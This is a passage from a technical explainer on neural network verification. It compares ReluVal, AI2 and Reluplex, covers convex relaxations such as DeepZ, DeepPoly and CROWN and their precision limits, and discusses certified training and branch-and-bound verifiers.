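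Splitting on whether the first ReLU is active settles both versions at once. If it is active, x is at least 1/3, so the second ReLU is active too and the two terms cancel. If it is inactive, x is at most 1/3 and both terms are 0.

The convergence theorem is consistent with this. It promises bounds as close to the true range as anyone likes, but not bounds that equal it. What ReluVal can guarantee, if it keeps halving every input that matters, depends on the margin:

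- If the property holds with some margin, the bounds eventually fall within that margin and ReluVal proves it.
- If the output exceeds a limit that it was allowed to reach, it also does so on a small region around the counterexample, because the network is continuous. Some midpoint eventually lands there.
- If the property holds with no margin, ReluVal may never finish.

A strict condition can also keep ReluVal from deciding a property that is violated. The condition |x − 1/3| > 0, for example, fails only at x = 1/3, which is never a midpoint, so ReluVal would neither prove the property nor find the counterexample.

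*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) gives a less artificial example, a network that computes max(x, y) as ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x) for inputs in [0, 1]. The output never exceeds 1, but the second ReLU changes state along the diagonal y = x. Cuts parallel to the axes always leave some boxes that the diagonal crosses, including one at the corner where both inputs are 1, and the upper bound for that box stays above 1. ReluVal's check for monotone inputs could complete this proof if it accepted derivatives that are sometimes zero, since the output never falls as either input rises. Wang and colleagues state the check only for derivatives that are always positive or always negative.

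Hjort and Rezine's own tool, DCut, cuts the input region along the diagonal instead and needs only one split. They built it on ReluVal and compared the two on the ACAS Xu networks. DCut analysed fewer pieces than ReluVal in 93.53% of the instances, and in one case it closed 17,532 pieces where ReluVal closed 621,592. But it was faster in only 11.58% of the instances, because slanted cuts require solving linear programs to find the new input bounds.

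*PREMAP* (2024) makes the same distinction between input splitting and ReLU splitting for the related problem of proving that at least a given share of the inputs meets a condition. Its algorithm is sound with input splitting, but sound and complete with ReLU splitting.

Liu and colleagues classify ReluVal among methods that are sound but incomplete because of over-approximation. Wang and colleagues describe two possible outcomes, a guarantee that the property holds or a counterexample, but their workflow also has a third, a timeout after a preset number of iterations. They also say that refinement always converges in finitely many steps, which is true for any fixed tolerance but is weaker than completeness.

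That label is strictly correct, but ReluVal differs greatly from AI2. With more time, ReluVal can settle any property with a margin, while AI2's answer never changes once its domain is fixed. A trained network would rarely reach a limit exactly, so running out of time is the more common problem. Liu and colleagues ran a simplified version of ReluVal, which stops after a set number of iterations, on an easier form of ACAS Xu property 10. It returned "unknown" after 0.02 seconds, whereas the original tool proves the full property.

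### What Wang and colleagues measured

Wang and colleagues state that symbolic intervals reduced the overestimation of output bounds by 85.67% compared with plain intervals. They give this figure in their introduction without saying which networks and regions it covers. Their evaluation instead measures how much each technique improves the search:

| Technique | Reduction in average depth | Reduction in running time |
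|---|---|---|
| Symbolic intervals | 49.28% | 99.99% |
| Choosing inputs by influence | 10.85% | 96.04% |
| Monotone inputs | 0.497% | 16.91% |

A slightly shallower tree can save a lot of time because the number of pieces can double at each level. A tree that is 20 levels deep everywhere has about a million leaves, while one with 10 levels has about a thousand, so halving the depth would remove about 99.9% of the work. In its first tests, ReluVal with all three techniques was on average 200 times as fast as Reluplex.

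Wang and colleagues also compared ReluVal with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which follows gradients from a starting input towards a misclassified one. On 40 ACAS Xu properties that have counterexamples, the attack found counterexamples for 24 with 50 random starting points and for 6 with 10. ReluVal needs no starting point and found counterexamples for all 40.

The other tests used an MNIST network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 512 neurons. According to the introduction, ReluVal proved 39.4% of 5,000 random test images robust when each pixel could change by up to 5, presumably on a scale from 0 to 255. The detailed results suggest a weaker claim, because Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 images at each bound from 1 to 5. ReluVal proved 956 of them robust at a bound of 1 and 721 at a bound of 2, and the share then dropped quickly towards zero. The 5,000 therefore probably counts each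 image five times, once per bound. If so, 39.4% is 1,970 proofs, with 1,677 of them at the two smallest bounds and 293 at the other three.

### Why input splitting suits few inputs

The error bound 2L · w(X) / N shrinks as N grows, but N is the number of parts each input's range is split into, so covering a region with d inputs takes Nᵈ boxes. (The formula printed in the ReluVal paper joins only N of them, those that take the same numbered part of every range.) Halving every range once gives 32 boxes for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

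ReluVal avoids most of these boxes by splitting only where needed, but each split narrows the output bounds less when there are many inputs. Suppose every input contributes equally to the width of the bounds. Halving one input's range then narrows them by 10% if there are five inputs, but by only about 0.06% if there are 784. Either way, the verifier has two pieces to check instead of one. ReluVal can therefore verify image networks mainly when the bounds from the first pass are almost tight enough to prove the property, as they often are for very small changes to the pixels.

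The number of ReLUs matters less directly. A network with five inputs and thousands of neurons has only five ranges to halve, although a larger network usually has looser bounds and needs more halvings. Case splits can work better for image classifiers, because a robustness check with a small perturbation bound may leave only a few dozen ReLUs unstable while all 784 pixels can vary.

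## How did the three compare in their first tests?

In 2018, Reluplex was the leading verifier. Gehr and colleagues compared AI2 with it on image classifiers with 784 inputs, and Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with it on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs. Both teams reported that their own tool far outperformed Reluplex, but neither ran the other's tool.

### AI2 against Reluplex

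Gehr and colleagues ran AI2 and Reluplex on their seven fully connected MNIST networks, with 60 brightening properties per network and a limit of one hour per property. They ran AI2 once with single zonotopes and once with sets of up to 64 zonotopes. The server had two Intel Xeon E5-2690 processors and 512 GB of memory, but they don't report how many cores each tool used. They left out the convolutional networks because Reluplex couldn't handle them.

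On the five networks with up to 600 neurons, Reluplex typically finished within a few minutes and the two tools proved roughly the same properties. AI2 proved slightly more on the smaller networks, which Gehr and colleagues put down to Reluplex crashing on some properties. The two largest networks gave very different results:

| Network | Neurons | Proved by AI2 with 64 zonotopes | Proved by Reluplex |
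|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers of 200 | 1,200 | 57 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| 9 layers of 200 | 1,800 | 45 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

A somewhat longer time limit would not have helped Reluplex much. Gehr and colleagues also ran it with no time limit, on properties that AI2 had already proved for the large networks, and it often took more than 24 hours.

Counting only proofs understates Reluplex's results, because it also disproved some properties of the largest network and returned counterexamples, which AI2 can't do. Gehr and colleagues don't say how many counterexamples there were, but AI2's results limit the number. If AI2's proofs are correct, at least 57 of the 60 properties hold on the first network in the table, so Reluplex can have disproved at most three and settled at most six in total. On the second network, it can have settled at most 15. AI2 therefore settled many more properties than Reluplex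 on both networks, even if counterexamples count.

There is less reason to prefer AI2 on the smaller networks. Reluplex proved about as much there, and it could also show that a property was false where AI2 would have been inconclusive.

The choice of problems probably helped AI2 too. Some of the brightening properties allow only tiny changes to the image. Gehr and colleagues didn't try the ACAS Xu properties, and a single pass would probably have proved few of them, given how often ReluVal had to split the same regions.

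### ReluVal against Reluplex

Wang and colleagues ran ReluVal and Reluplex on the ten ACAS Xu properties from the Reluplex paper and added five of their own, numbered 11 to 15. "Over" marks properties on which Reluplex reached a time limit.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex, seconds | ReluVal, seconds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | over 443,561 | 14,603 | over 30 |
| 2 | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 1 |
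| 3 | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 2 |
| 4 | 42 | 13,920 | 442 | 32 |
| 5 | 1 | 23,213 | 217 | 107 |
| 6 | 1 | 220,331 | 47 | 4,729 |
| 7 | 1 | over 86,400 | 9,240 | over 9 |
| 8 | 1 | 43,200 | 40 | 1,069 |
| 9 | 1 | 116,442 | 15,640 | 7 |
| 10 | 1 | 23,683 | 11 | 2,165 |
| 11 | 1 | 4,395 | 28 | 158 |
| 12 | 1 | 2,556 | 0.1 | 24,580 |
| 13 | 1 | over 172,800 | 148 | over 1,166 |
| 14 | 2 | over 172,811 | 289 | over 598 |
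| 15 | 2 | 31,328 | 877 | 36 |

ReluVal was faster in every row, and it settled all four properties on which Reluplex had timed out. Property 2 covers 34 networks instead of the original 36 because Wang and colleagues left out two on which Reluplex had returned false counterexamples. Reluplex's time on property 8 is almost exactly 12 hours, so that run may also have reached a time limit, although the paper doesn't mark it as a timeout.

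The best-known result from this comparison is that ReluVal proved property 1 in 4 hours and 3 minutes, while Reluplex had left it open after more than 5 days. Both times are totals over 45 networks, so ReluVal averaged about five and a half minutes per network. Katz and colleagues had already proved the property for 41 of the 45 networks in their own tests of Reluplex, so ReluVal added the last four proofs and a much shorter running time.

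### The 200-fold average

Wang and colleagues say that ReluVal was 200 times as fast as Reluplex on average, without explaining how they calculated this. None of the usual averages of the table gives 200:

- The arithmetic mean of the 15 speed-ups is about 2,300, mostly because of property 12.
- The geometric mean is about 120.
- The median is 107.
- The ratio of the total times is about 8.5.

All four figures are based on Reluplex's time when it stopped, so the true values could be higher. The last figure is the most relevant for someone who wants to check all 15 properties, which would take Reluplex at least 17.5 days and ReluVal about two days. Property 2 alone accounts for two thirds of ReluVal's time. The median speed-up is about 31 on the ten properties from the Reluplex paper and 598 on the five that Wang and colleagues added.

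The hardware makes the speed-ups harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report 8 cores in their abstract and 16 in their description of the set-up. They don't say how many Reluplex used, but they describe solvers of its kind as hard to parallelise, so it may well have run on one. If so, ReluVal could have used more total processor time than Reluplex on properties 2, 3 and 9, because it runs in parallel and was less than eight times as fast on those properties. A user with eight cores could also have run eight copies of Reluplex at once on properties 1 to 4, since each property was checked on dozens of separate networks.

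Reluplex's times vary between papers. On the six properties it proved in both sets of tests, it took 12% to 24% longer in those by Wang and colleagues than in the original ones. The difference is much larger in a later rerun, reported in *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (2023), where Reluplex finished none of the 45 networks for property 1 in 24 hours. At the original pace, it should have finished about nine, even if the 24 hours covered all the networks together. Differences in hardware or configuration can evidently change a result from mostly proved to nothing proved, so there is good reason for caution when one team runs another team's tool.

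### AI2 and ReluVal on the same problems

Wang and colleagues wrote that methods like AI2 tend to raise many false alarms on networks not specially trained for verification, but they didn't test this.

The first broad comparison by another group, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017), first appeared before AI2 and ReluVal and includes neither. Every tool had one processor core, 20 GB of memory and two hours per property, and counterexamples counted only if they were valid. Reluplex was the best of the existing tools on ACAS Xu, solving 79.26% of 188 properties. BaBSB, the best of the new methods in the paper, solved 98.40% within one hour.

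Liu and colleagues ran all three methods, but in simplified versions they had written in the programming language Julia for teaching. They chose readability over speed, and some of the running times don't reflect how fast the original tools were. On a toy network with four hidden neurons, for example, AI2 took 250.53 seconds, though the original AI2 took only seconds on far larger networks. Reluplex took 0.0014 seconds on the toy network, and ReluVal took less than 0.0001.

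On the easier form of ACAS Xu property 10, Reluplex found a proof in 49 minutes, ReluVal returned "unknown" almost immediately, and the Julia version of AI2 reached the 24-hour limit. Neither Reluplex nor ReluVal finished any of 150 MNIST properties within 2,500 seconds. AI2's MNIST results are not comparable with these, because AI2 had to show that the correct digit outscored all nine others, while Reluplex and ReluVal only had to show that it outscored one.

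The same study includes a more useful comparison, of the bounds each method computes without any splitting. On an MNIST network with ten hidden layers of 20 neurons, zonotopes generally gave tighter bounds than ReluVal's symbolic intervals, and took 8.7 milliseconds instead of 135. Boxes gave the loosest bounds and took 0.09 milliseconds. The order of tightness was the same on a second network, which had random weights. But the zonotope bounds exactly matched those of another method, Fast-Lin. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) reports the same match for DeepZ, AI2's successor. Liu and colleagues were therefore probably testing DeepZ's way of handling a ReLU, not the cut and join in the original AI2.

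*Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to a three-way comparison. It introduced Charon, a verifier that searches for counterexamples by following gradients, tries to prove the property with AI2's shapes, and splits the input region if both fail. Its benchmark has 602 brightening problems on seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Each tool had 1,000 seconds of processor time per problem, summed over all cores, so running in parallel gave no advantage.

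| Tool | Problems Charon solved for each one this tool solved |
|---|---|
| AI2, 64 zonotopes | 1.6 |
| AI2, single zonotopes | 1.8 |
| ReluVal | 2.6 |
| Reluplex | 16.6 |

By these ratios, AI2 solved roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times as many problems as ReluVal, and ReluVal solved about six times as many as Reluplex. The first comparison is approximate because AI2's tests also included 17 problems on a convolutional network, which the other two tools couldn't handle.

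This ranking has weaknesses. Anderson and colleagues had no access to the original AI2, so they reimplemented it from the published description, using the same underlying library as Charon. One of these colleagues, Swarat Chaudhuri, also co-wrote the AI2 paper, and the brightening problems follow that paper's design. The time limit was short for Reluplex, which had needed hours for many of its ACAS Xu proofs.

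The test also counted counterexamples separately, on the 585 problems without the convolutional network. Charon found 123, Reluplex one and ReluVal none. On ACAS Xu, by contrast, ReluVal had found counterexamples for all 40 of the violated properties that Wang and colleagues tried. With hundreds of inputs, ReluVal can test midpoints in only a tiny part of the region before time runs out.

### Five inputs or 784

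The number of inputs probably explains much of the difference between ReluVal's results on ACAS Xu and on images. ReluVal's developers found the same pattern when they introduced its successor, Neurify, in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018). They describe ReluVal as efficient on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but report that it always timed out on MNIST once each pixel could change by 5 or more. With tighter bounds, ReluVal settled 15% more MNIST cases on average. Neurify, which uses the same tighter bounds but splits on ReLUs instead of inputs, settled up to 65% more cases than ReluVal.

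When a network has few inputs, the choice of what to split seems to matter less. Bunel and colleagues tested a version of their method that halved input ranges and another that fixed ReLU states on ACAS Xu, and found only a small difference. Input splitting did make it practical to estimate the benefit of each possible split before choosing one, which brought a large gain. So input splitting alone doesn't explain ReluVal's lead over Reluplex on these networks. ReluVal's bounds also take very little computation, and it checks many pieces in parallel.

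Zonotopes can also do well on ACAS Xu when combined with input splitting. Singh and colleagues divided the input region of property 9 into 6,300 equal parts and checked each with RefineZono, which starts with DeepZ's zonotopes and calls an exact solver where they fail. The proof took 227 seconds, compared with 15,640 for ReluVal and 116,442 for Reluplex in the earlier tests. The tests ran on different machines, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a 69-fold speedup over ReluVal.

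## How tight can bounds be without splitting?

AI2's zonotopes and ReluVal's symbolic intervals lose precision only at unstable ReLUs, since both handle weighted sums exactly. Later one-pass methods therefore used better approximations of the ReLU, which gave much tighter bounds. But there is a limit to how tight the bounds can be when a method approximates each neuron separately.

### The triangle relaxation

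Suppose the bounds on a ReLU's weighted sum z are l and u, with l below zero and u above it. On a graph of the output h against z, the ReLU runs along the axis from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The smallest convex shape that contains both segments is the triangle with these three corners:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, the third inequality is h ≤ 0.5z + 0.5. At z = 0 it allows outputs up to 0.5, although the ReLU returns 0 there. Tighter bounds l and u give a smaller triangle.

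If a verifier replaces every unstable ReLU with its triangle, the network becomes one linear program, whose maximum is an upper bound on the output. But constructing the triangles requires l and u for every hidden neuron, and finding the best values takes two more linear programs per neuron. This is slow for large networks, so most tools use simpler shapes that don't require a solver.

### DeepZ

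AI2 cuts a zonotope in two at each unstable ReLU and joins the pieces, which is slow and imprecise. DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* in 2018, replaces these steps with one formula:

h = λz + μ + με, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

Each unstable ReLU gets its own error term ε, which ranges over [−1, 1]. The formula describes a parallelogram that shares the triangle's upper edge and has a parallel lower edge through the origin. Singh and colleagues proved that no zonotope that changes only this neuron's formula has a smaller area in the graph of h against z. The parallelogram's area is still twice the triangle's.

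In the small network for |x| on [−1, 1], both ReLUs have the bounds −1 and 1, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25:

- h₁ = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25ε₁
- h₂ = −0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25ε₂

When DeepZ adds these, the x terms cancel and leave y = 0.5 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.25ε₂. The output range is exactly [0, 1], which proves the limit of 1.2 with a single zonotope. AI2 needed two zonotopes for this proof, and ReluVal had to split the input. DeepZ succeeds because each output keeps an approximate link to x. However, the zonotope also contains impossible values, such as h₁ = −0.5 at x = −1.

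On an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, DeepZ was up to 2.5 times as fast as Fast-Lin, whose bounds it matches. AI2 was slower than both and proved far fewer robustness properties.

### DeepPoly and CROWN

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which keeps the triangle's upper line but only one of its two lower lines. Keeping both could make the number of constraints grow exponentially as the analysis moves through the layers. DeepPoly chooses the line that leaves the smaller area, which is h ≥ 0 if u ≤ −l and h ≥ z otherwise. CROWN, published in 2018, works the same way, and *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) calls the two methods mathematically identical.

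Both methods compute bounds by backward substitution. The verifier starts with the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with its upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. It then writes the weighted sums in terms of the layer before and repeats until only the network's inputs remain, where it substitutes the ends of the input ranges. It has to do this for every hidden neuron too, because the lines depend on l and u.

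In an example from the DeepPoly paper, two inputs p and q range over [−1, 1], and two hidden neurons compute h₁ = ReLU(p + q) and h₂ = ReLU(p − q). Each weighted sum lies in [−2, 2], so the upper line is h ≤ 0.5z + 1. For the sum of the two neurons, backward substitution gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.5(p + q) + 1 + 0.5(p − q) + 1 = p + 2,

which is at most 3. Adding the two intervals gives 4, and the true maximum is 2.

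The lower bound h ≥ αz is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1, not just for the triangle's two lower edges, since αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. A later version of CROWN, alpha-CROWN, gives each unstable ReLU its own slope α and adjusts the slopes step by step to improve the final bound. Any slopes in this range give a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time.

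### A true property that the triangle can't prove

For x in [−1, 1], the output of the network y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2 ReLU(x) is 0 up to x = −0.5, rises to 0.5 at x = 0 and then falls to −0.5 at x = 1. The property y ≤ 0.6 therefore holds.

The first weighted sum lies in [−0.5, 1.5], so the first ReLU's upper line is 0.75(x + 1). The second ReLU has a negative coefficient, so an upper bound on y needs its lower line, αx. Together they give

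y ≤ 0.75 + (0.75 − 2α)x.

| Method | Lower line for ReLU(x) | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0 | 1.5 |
| DeepPoly | 0 | 1.5 |
| DeepZ | 0.5x | 1 |
| alpha-CROWN, best slope | 0.375x | 0.75 |
| Triangle | both 0 and x | 0.75 |
| True maximum | – | 0.5 |

DeepPoly does worse than DeepZ here, although it is usually more precise in tests. The best slope cancels the x term, which gives the same bound as the triangle without solving a linear program. But neither the best slope nor the triangle can give a bound below 0.75. At x = 0, the first triangle allows an output of 0.75 instead of the true 0.5, the second allows 0, and no constraint connects the two. One split at x = 0 would close the gap.

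### The single-neuron limit

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that a family of methods shares this limit. If a method relaxes each ReLU separately, in terms of its own weighted sum, its bounds can't be better than those of the triangle with the best possible l and u. The family includes Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly, as well as methods that solve a dual problem, which replaces each constraint with a penalty for breaking it. The limit is the same even when the penalties are on the exact ReLU equations.

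Salman and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by computing the best triangle bounds on a cluster of 1,000 machines, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The percentages in the table are bounds on the robust error of MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies either as they are or after some allowed change.

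| Training | Allowed change per pixel | Lower bound from an attack | Range from an exact solver with a one-hour limit | Upper bound from triangles | Upper bound from a faster method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On bounds | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

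In the second row, the exact solver proved about 66% of the images robust, while the triangles proved only 38%. Therefore, at least 27% of the images were robust, but no method in the family could prove it. The best triangles gained about ten percentage points over the faster method but took far more computing time.

They also measured, on ten MNIST images, the largest change for which they could prove robustness using triangles. For networks with standard or adversarial training, it was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest change with which an attack succeeded. Part of that gap may be due to the attack missing closer counterexamples.

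### Constraints on several neurons

A verifier can get past the limit by relaxing several neurons together. In the example above, h₁ − 2h₂ ≤ 0.5 is true for every allowed x, but the two triangles don't imply it. A method that relaxes both ReLUs together can use the fact that the first weighted sum is always 0.5 more than the second. It can then derive this inequality and obtain the exact maximum. k-ReLU (2019) and PRIMA (2022) compute such constraints for groups of neurons in the same layer.

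Grouping ReLUs doesn't help when a network has only one unstable ReLU. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) discusses the network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1. The triangle and k-ReLU both give an upper bound of 1.5. But since x₁ is at most 1, the ReLU's output is at most 1 − x₂, and adding x₂ gives the exact bound of 1. The triangle misses this constraint because it relates the ReLU's output only to the difference x₁ − x₂, not to x₁ and x₂ separately. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) adds constraints that make the relaxation of a single neuron tighter than the triangle. In its tests, a fast algorithm with these constraints proved more than the strongest possible method limited to the triangle.

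Multi-neuron constraints are also limited. Mao and colleagues give an example in which the first part of a network turns two inputs into a pair (u₁, u₂), and the second part computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The first part can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1), and the smallest true output is 1. Any convex shape that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the second part returns 0. A verifier that passes convex shapes from layer to layer therefore cannot prove that the output is at least 0.5, however many neurons it considers at once.

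Constraints that span several layers can solve this example but fail on others. For any fixed fraction of the layers less than the whole, Mao and colleagues construct a network on which even the best convex relaxation of that many consecutive layers has an arbitrarily large error. So no such relaxation can be complete by itself.

The amount of computation is the more immediate problem. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) choose only two or three neurons from one layer, using a score that estimates which ones loosen the output bounds most. Even so, the number of ways to combine the neurons in a constraint grows quickly, from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four. They added the method to Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, and used it only before the first split. They tested it on 344 robustness queries on MNIST networks,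 most of them with leaky ReLUs, which scale negative values down instead of replacing them with zero. Each query had a 235-minute limit.

| Bounds before the first split | Queries solved |
|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 |
| Multi-neuron constraints for two or three chosen neurons | 301 |
| Multi-neuron constraints for nearly all neurons | 94 |

The most thorough version did worst overall because it spent too long computing the bounds. But it did best on one of the six networks, solving all 36 queries, compared with 29 for the selective version and 10 for DeepPoly.

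### What interval bounds can prove

How much precision boxes lose depends on how a network computes its function. Suppose we add one neuron to the |x| network, so that its output becomes

y′ = 1 − ReLU(1 − y).

For x in [−1, 1], y never exceeds 1, so y′ equals y and the network still computes |x|. Box analysis again bounds y by [0, 2]. It then bounds 1 − y by [−1, 1], the ReLU of 1 − y by [0, 1], and y′ by [0, 1], which is the exact range of y′.

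Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved a general result of this kind in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*. For every continuous function on a closed, bounded region and every error δ above zero, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within δ of the function's true range on every box in the region. Their construction cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from small bumps, clipped in the same way as y′. For any box, the interval bounds are inexact on at most four slices, and the error on each is at most the slice's height. The theorem gives no method for training such a network.

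Exact bounds are harder to get. On [−0.5, 0.5], boxes give [0, 1] for y′, when the true range is [0, 0.5]. No ReLU network for |x| has exact interval bounds on every box. Baader and colleagues worked out in 2023 which piecewise linear functions of one input have a network that each relaxation bounds exactly on every box:

| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
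| Boxes | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly with a fixed lower line | yes | yes | open in 2023 |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open in 2023 |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes |

With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation can't always give exact bounds for very simple functions, such as the larger of two numbers. Every ReLU network that computes this function has inexact triangle bounds on some input box, so rewriting the network can't make them exact everywhere.

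Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, considered a classification problem in which a network must give a negative output at −2 and 2 and a positive output at 0. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a perfect classifier would be robust around each point for every radius below 1. Some networks achieve this, but interval bounds can't prove it for any of them. Such a network's output changes sign at exactly −1 and 1, so it is 0 at both. The theorem then shows that interval arithmetic includes 0 in the output range for some smaller interval strictly between −1 and 1, so it can't prove robustness around the middle point at some radius below 1.

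The impossibility applies only to a single network that has to work for every radius up to 1. For any fixed radius below 1, such as 0.99, the 2019 result guarantees a network that interval analysis can prove robust. The limit is stricter for networks with one hidden layer. If the labels alternate along a line of nine or more points spaced 2 apart, interval analysis can't prove any such network robust at radius 0.5.

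### Training for provability

These theorems do not rule out networks that are easy to verify, so one can try to train such networks. Standard training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Training for robustness would ideally minimise the worst loss over all allowed changes to an image, but computing that is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss on an altered image found by an attack, which is at most the worst loss. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst loss, computed from a verifier's bounds, by adjusting the weights until those bounds are tight enough to prove robustness.

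The choice of training can matter more than the choice of relaxation. Salman and colleagues found that the triangle relaxation overestimated the robust error by less than three percentage points on the network trained on bounds, but by at least 27 on the one trained on adversarial examples. DeepZ's best-known result also depends on training. It proved 97% of the robustness properties of a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, in 133 seconds on average, but that network had been through certified training.

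Boxes have worked better for training networks than tighter relaxations, even though their bounds are looser. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the smooth, continuous loss that loose bounds produce. A tighter relaxation can make the loss jump or change sharply when the weights shift slightly, which makes it harder to minimise.

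Networks trained purely on interval bounds are easy to verify with the same bounds, but they classify unaltered images poorly. In 2019, the best certified network for CIFAR-10 was provably robust on 32.04% of images when each pixel could change by up to 8/255. It classified only 49.49% of unaltered images correctly, while standard networks exceeded 95%.

Newer methods give up some of this ease of verification for accuracy. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the loss from interval bounds and the loss from an attack. SABR runs interval bounds on a smaller box around an altered image found by an attack, so its training loss gives no guarantee for the whole region. Interval bounds alone cannot verify many of the resulting networks, but verifiers that also split often can. According to De Palma, even those verifiers usually cannot finish in a reasonable time on networks trained purely adversarially.

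Much of the reported progress in certified training came from tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out that most papers compare a single setting per method, although every method can trade standard accuracy for provable robustness. They tuned each method automatically across the whole trade-off and often found better settings than the published ones. With equal tuning, the gains of recent years were smaller, especially for larger changes to the image. SABR generally did best at settings with high standard accuracy, and MTL-IBP at those with high provable robustness.

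De Palma improved results further by training networks to match the internal features of an adversarially trained network while still minimising a certified loss. These networks had much better provable robustness than the adversarially trained ones, and a better trade-off between robustness and accuracy than earlier certified training achieved. But the best certified networks still classify ordinary images less accurately than adversarially trained ones.

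## How do later complete verifiers combine bounds and case splits?

The triangle relaxation cannot prove that y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2 ReLU(x) is at most 0.6 on [−1, 1], because its best bound is 0.75. A single split is enough to finish the proof. Write h₁ for ReLU(x + 0.5) and h₂ for ReLU(x), and split on h₁:

- If h₁ is active, x is at least −0.5 and y = x + 0.5 − 2h₂. Since h₂ is never below 0.5x, y is at most x + 0.5 − x = 0.5.
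- If h₁ is inactive, x is at most −0.5. Then h₂ is inactive too, and y = 0.

The larger of these bounds is 0.5, which is also the true maximum. Most complete verifiers since 2018 work this way, computing bounds and splitting only where the bounds fail to prove the property. They differ mainly in how they compute the bounds and what they split.

### Branch and bound

Optimisation researchers have used this pattern since 1960 under the name branch and bound. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that it covers most complete verifiers. The verifier keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem, and repeats these steps:

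1. Take a subproblem from the list and compute an upper bound on the output.
2. If the bound is within the limit, drop the subproblem.
3. Otherwise, look for a counterexample in it, and stop if there is one.
4. Otherwise, split the subproblem and put both parts on the list.

When the list is empty, the property holds. AI2 carries out only the bounding step, while Reluplex and ReluVal carry out all of them:

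| Tool | Bounds | Search for counterexamples | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | Linear constraints, with 0 ≤ h ≤ u and h ≥ z for an unstable ReLU | Repairing ReLU pairs | ReLUs that need too many repairs |
| ReluVal | Symbolic intervals | Midpoints | The most influential input |

Reluplex's constraints are looser than the triangle because the upper limit u doesn't depend on z. At x = 0 they allow h₁ to be as high as 1.5, while the triangle allows at most 0.75, and the true value is 0.5.

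A split can fail to tighten the output bound if the verifier doesn't update its bounds on the other neurons. Suppose it splits on h₂ instead, at x = 0, but keeps the old triangle for h₁. That triangle still allows h₁ to be 0.75 at x = 0, which belongs to both subproblems, so the upper bound on y stays at 0.75. With updated bounds, h₁ is active for x ≥ 0, so y = 0.5 − x, which is at most 0.5. For x ≤ 0, the weighted sum of h₁ now lies in [−0.5, 0.5] instead of [−0.5, 1.5], and the smaller triangle also gives an upper bound of 0.5.

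Updating the bounds takes time. Bunel and colleagues compared Planet, a 2017 verifier that builds its triangles once, with their own version, which rebuilds them after every split. On the ACAS Xu networks, their version took 1.69 seconds per subproblem and Planet took 0.0015 seconds, but theirs still solved many more properties because it needed far fewer subproblems. But on convolutional MNIST networks, the version that rebuilt every triangle solved none of the easier properties within 100 seconds, while a method with looser bounds and a better choice of splits did well.

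### One binary variable per unstable ReLU

A verifier can also leave the splitting to a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode each unstable ReLU with a binary variable a and four inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
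- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u · a
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

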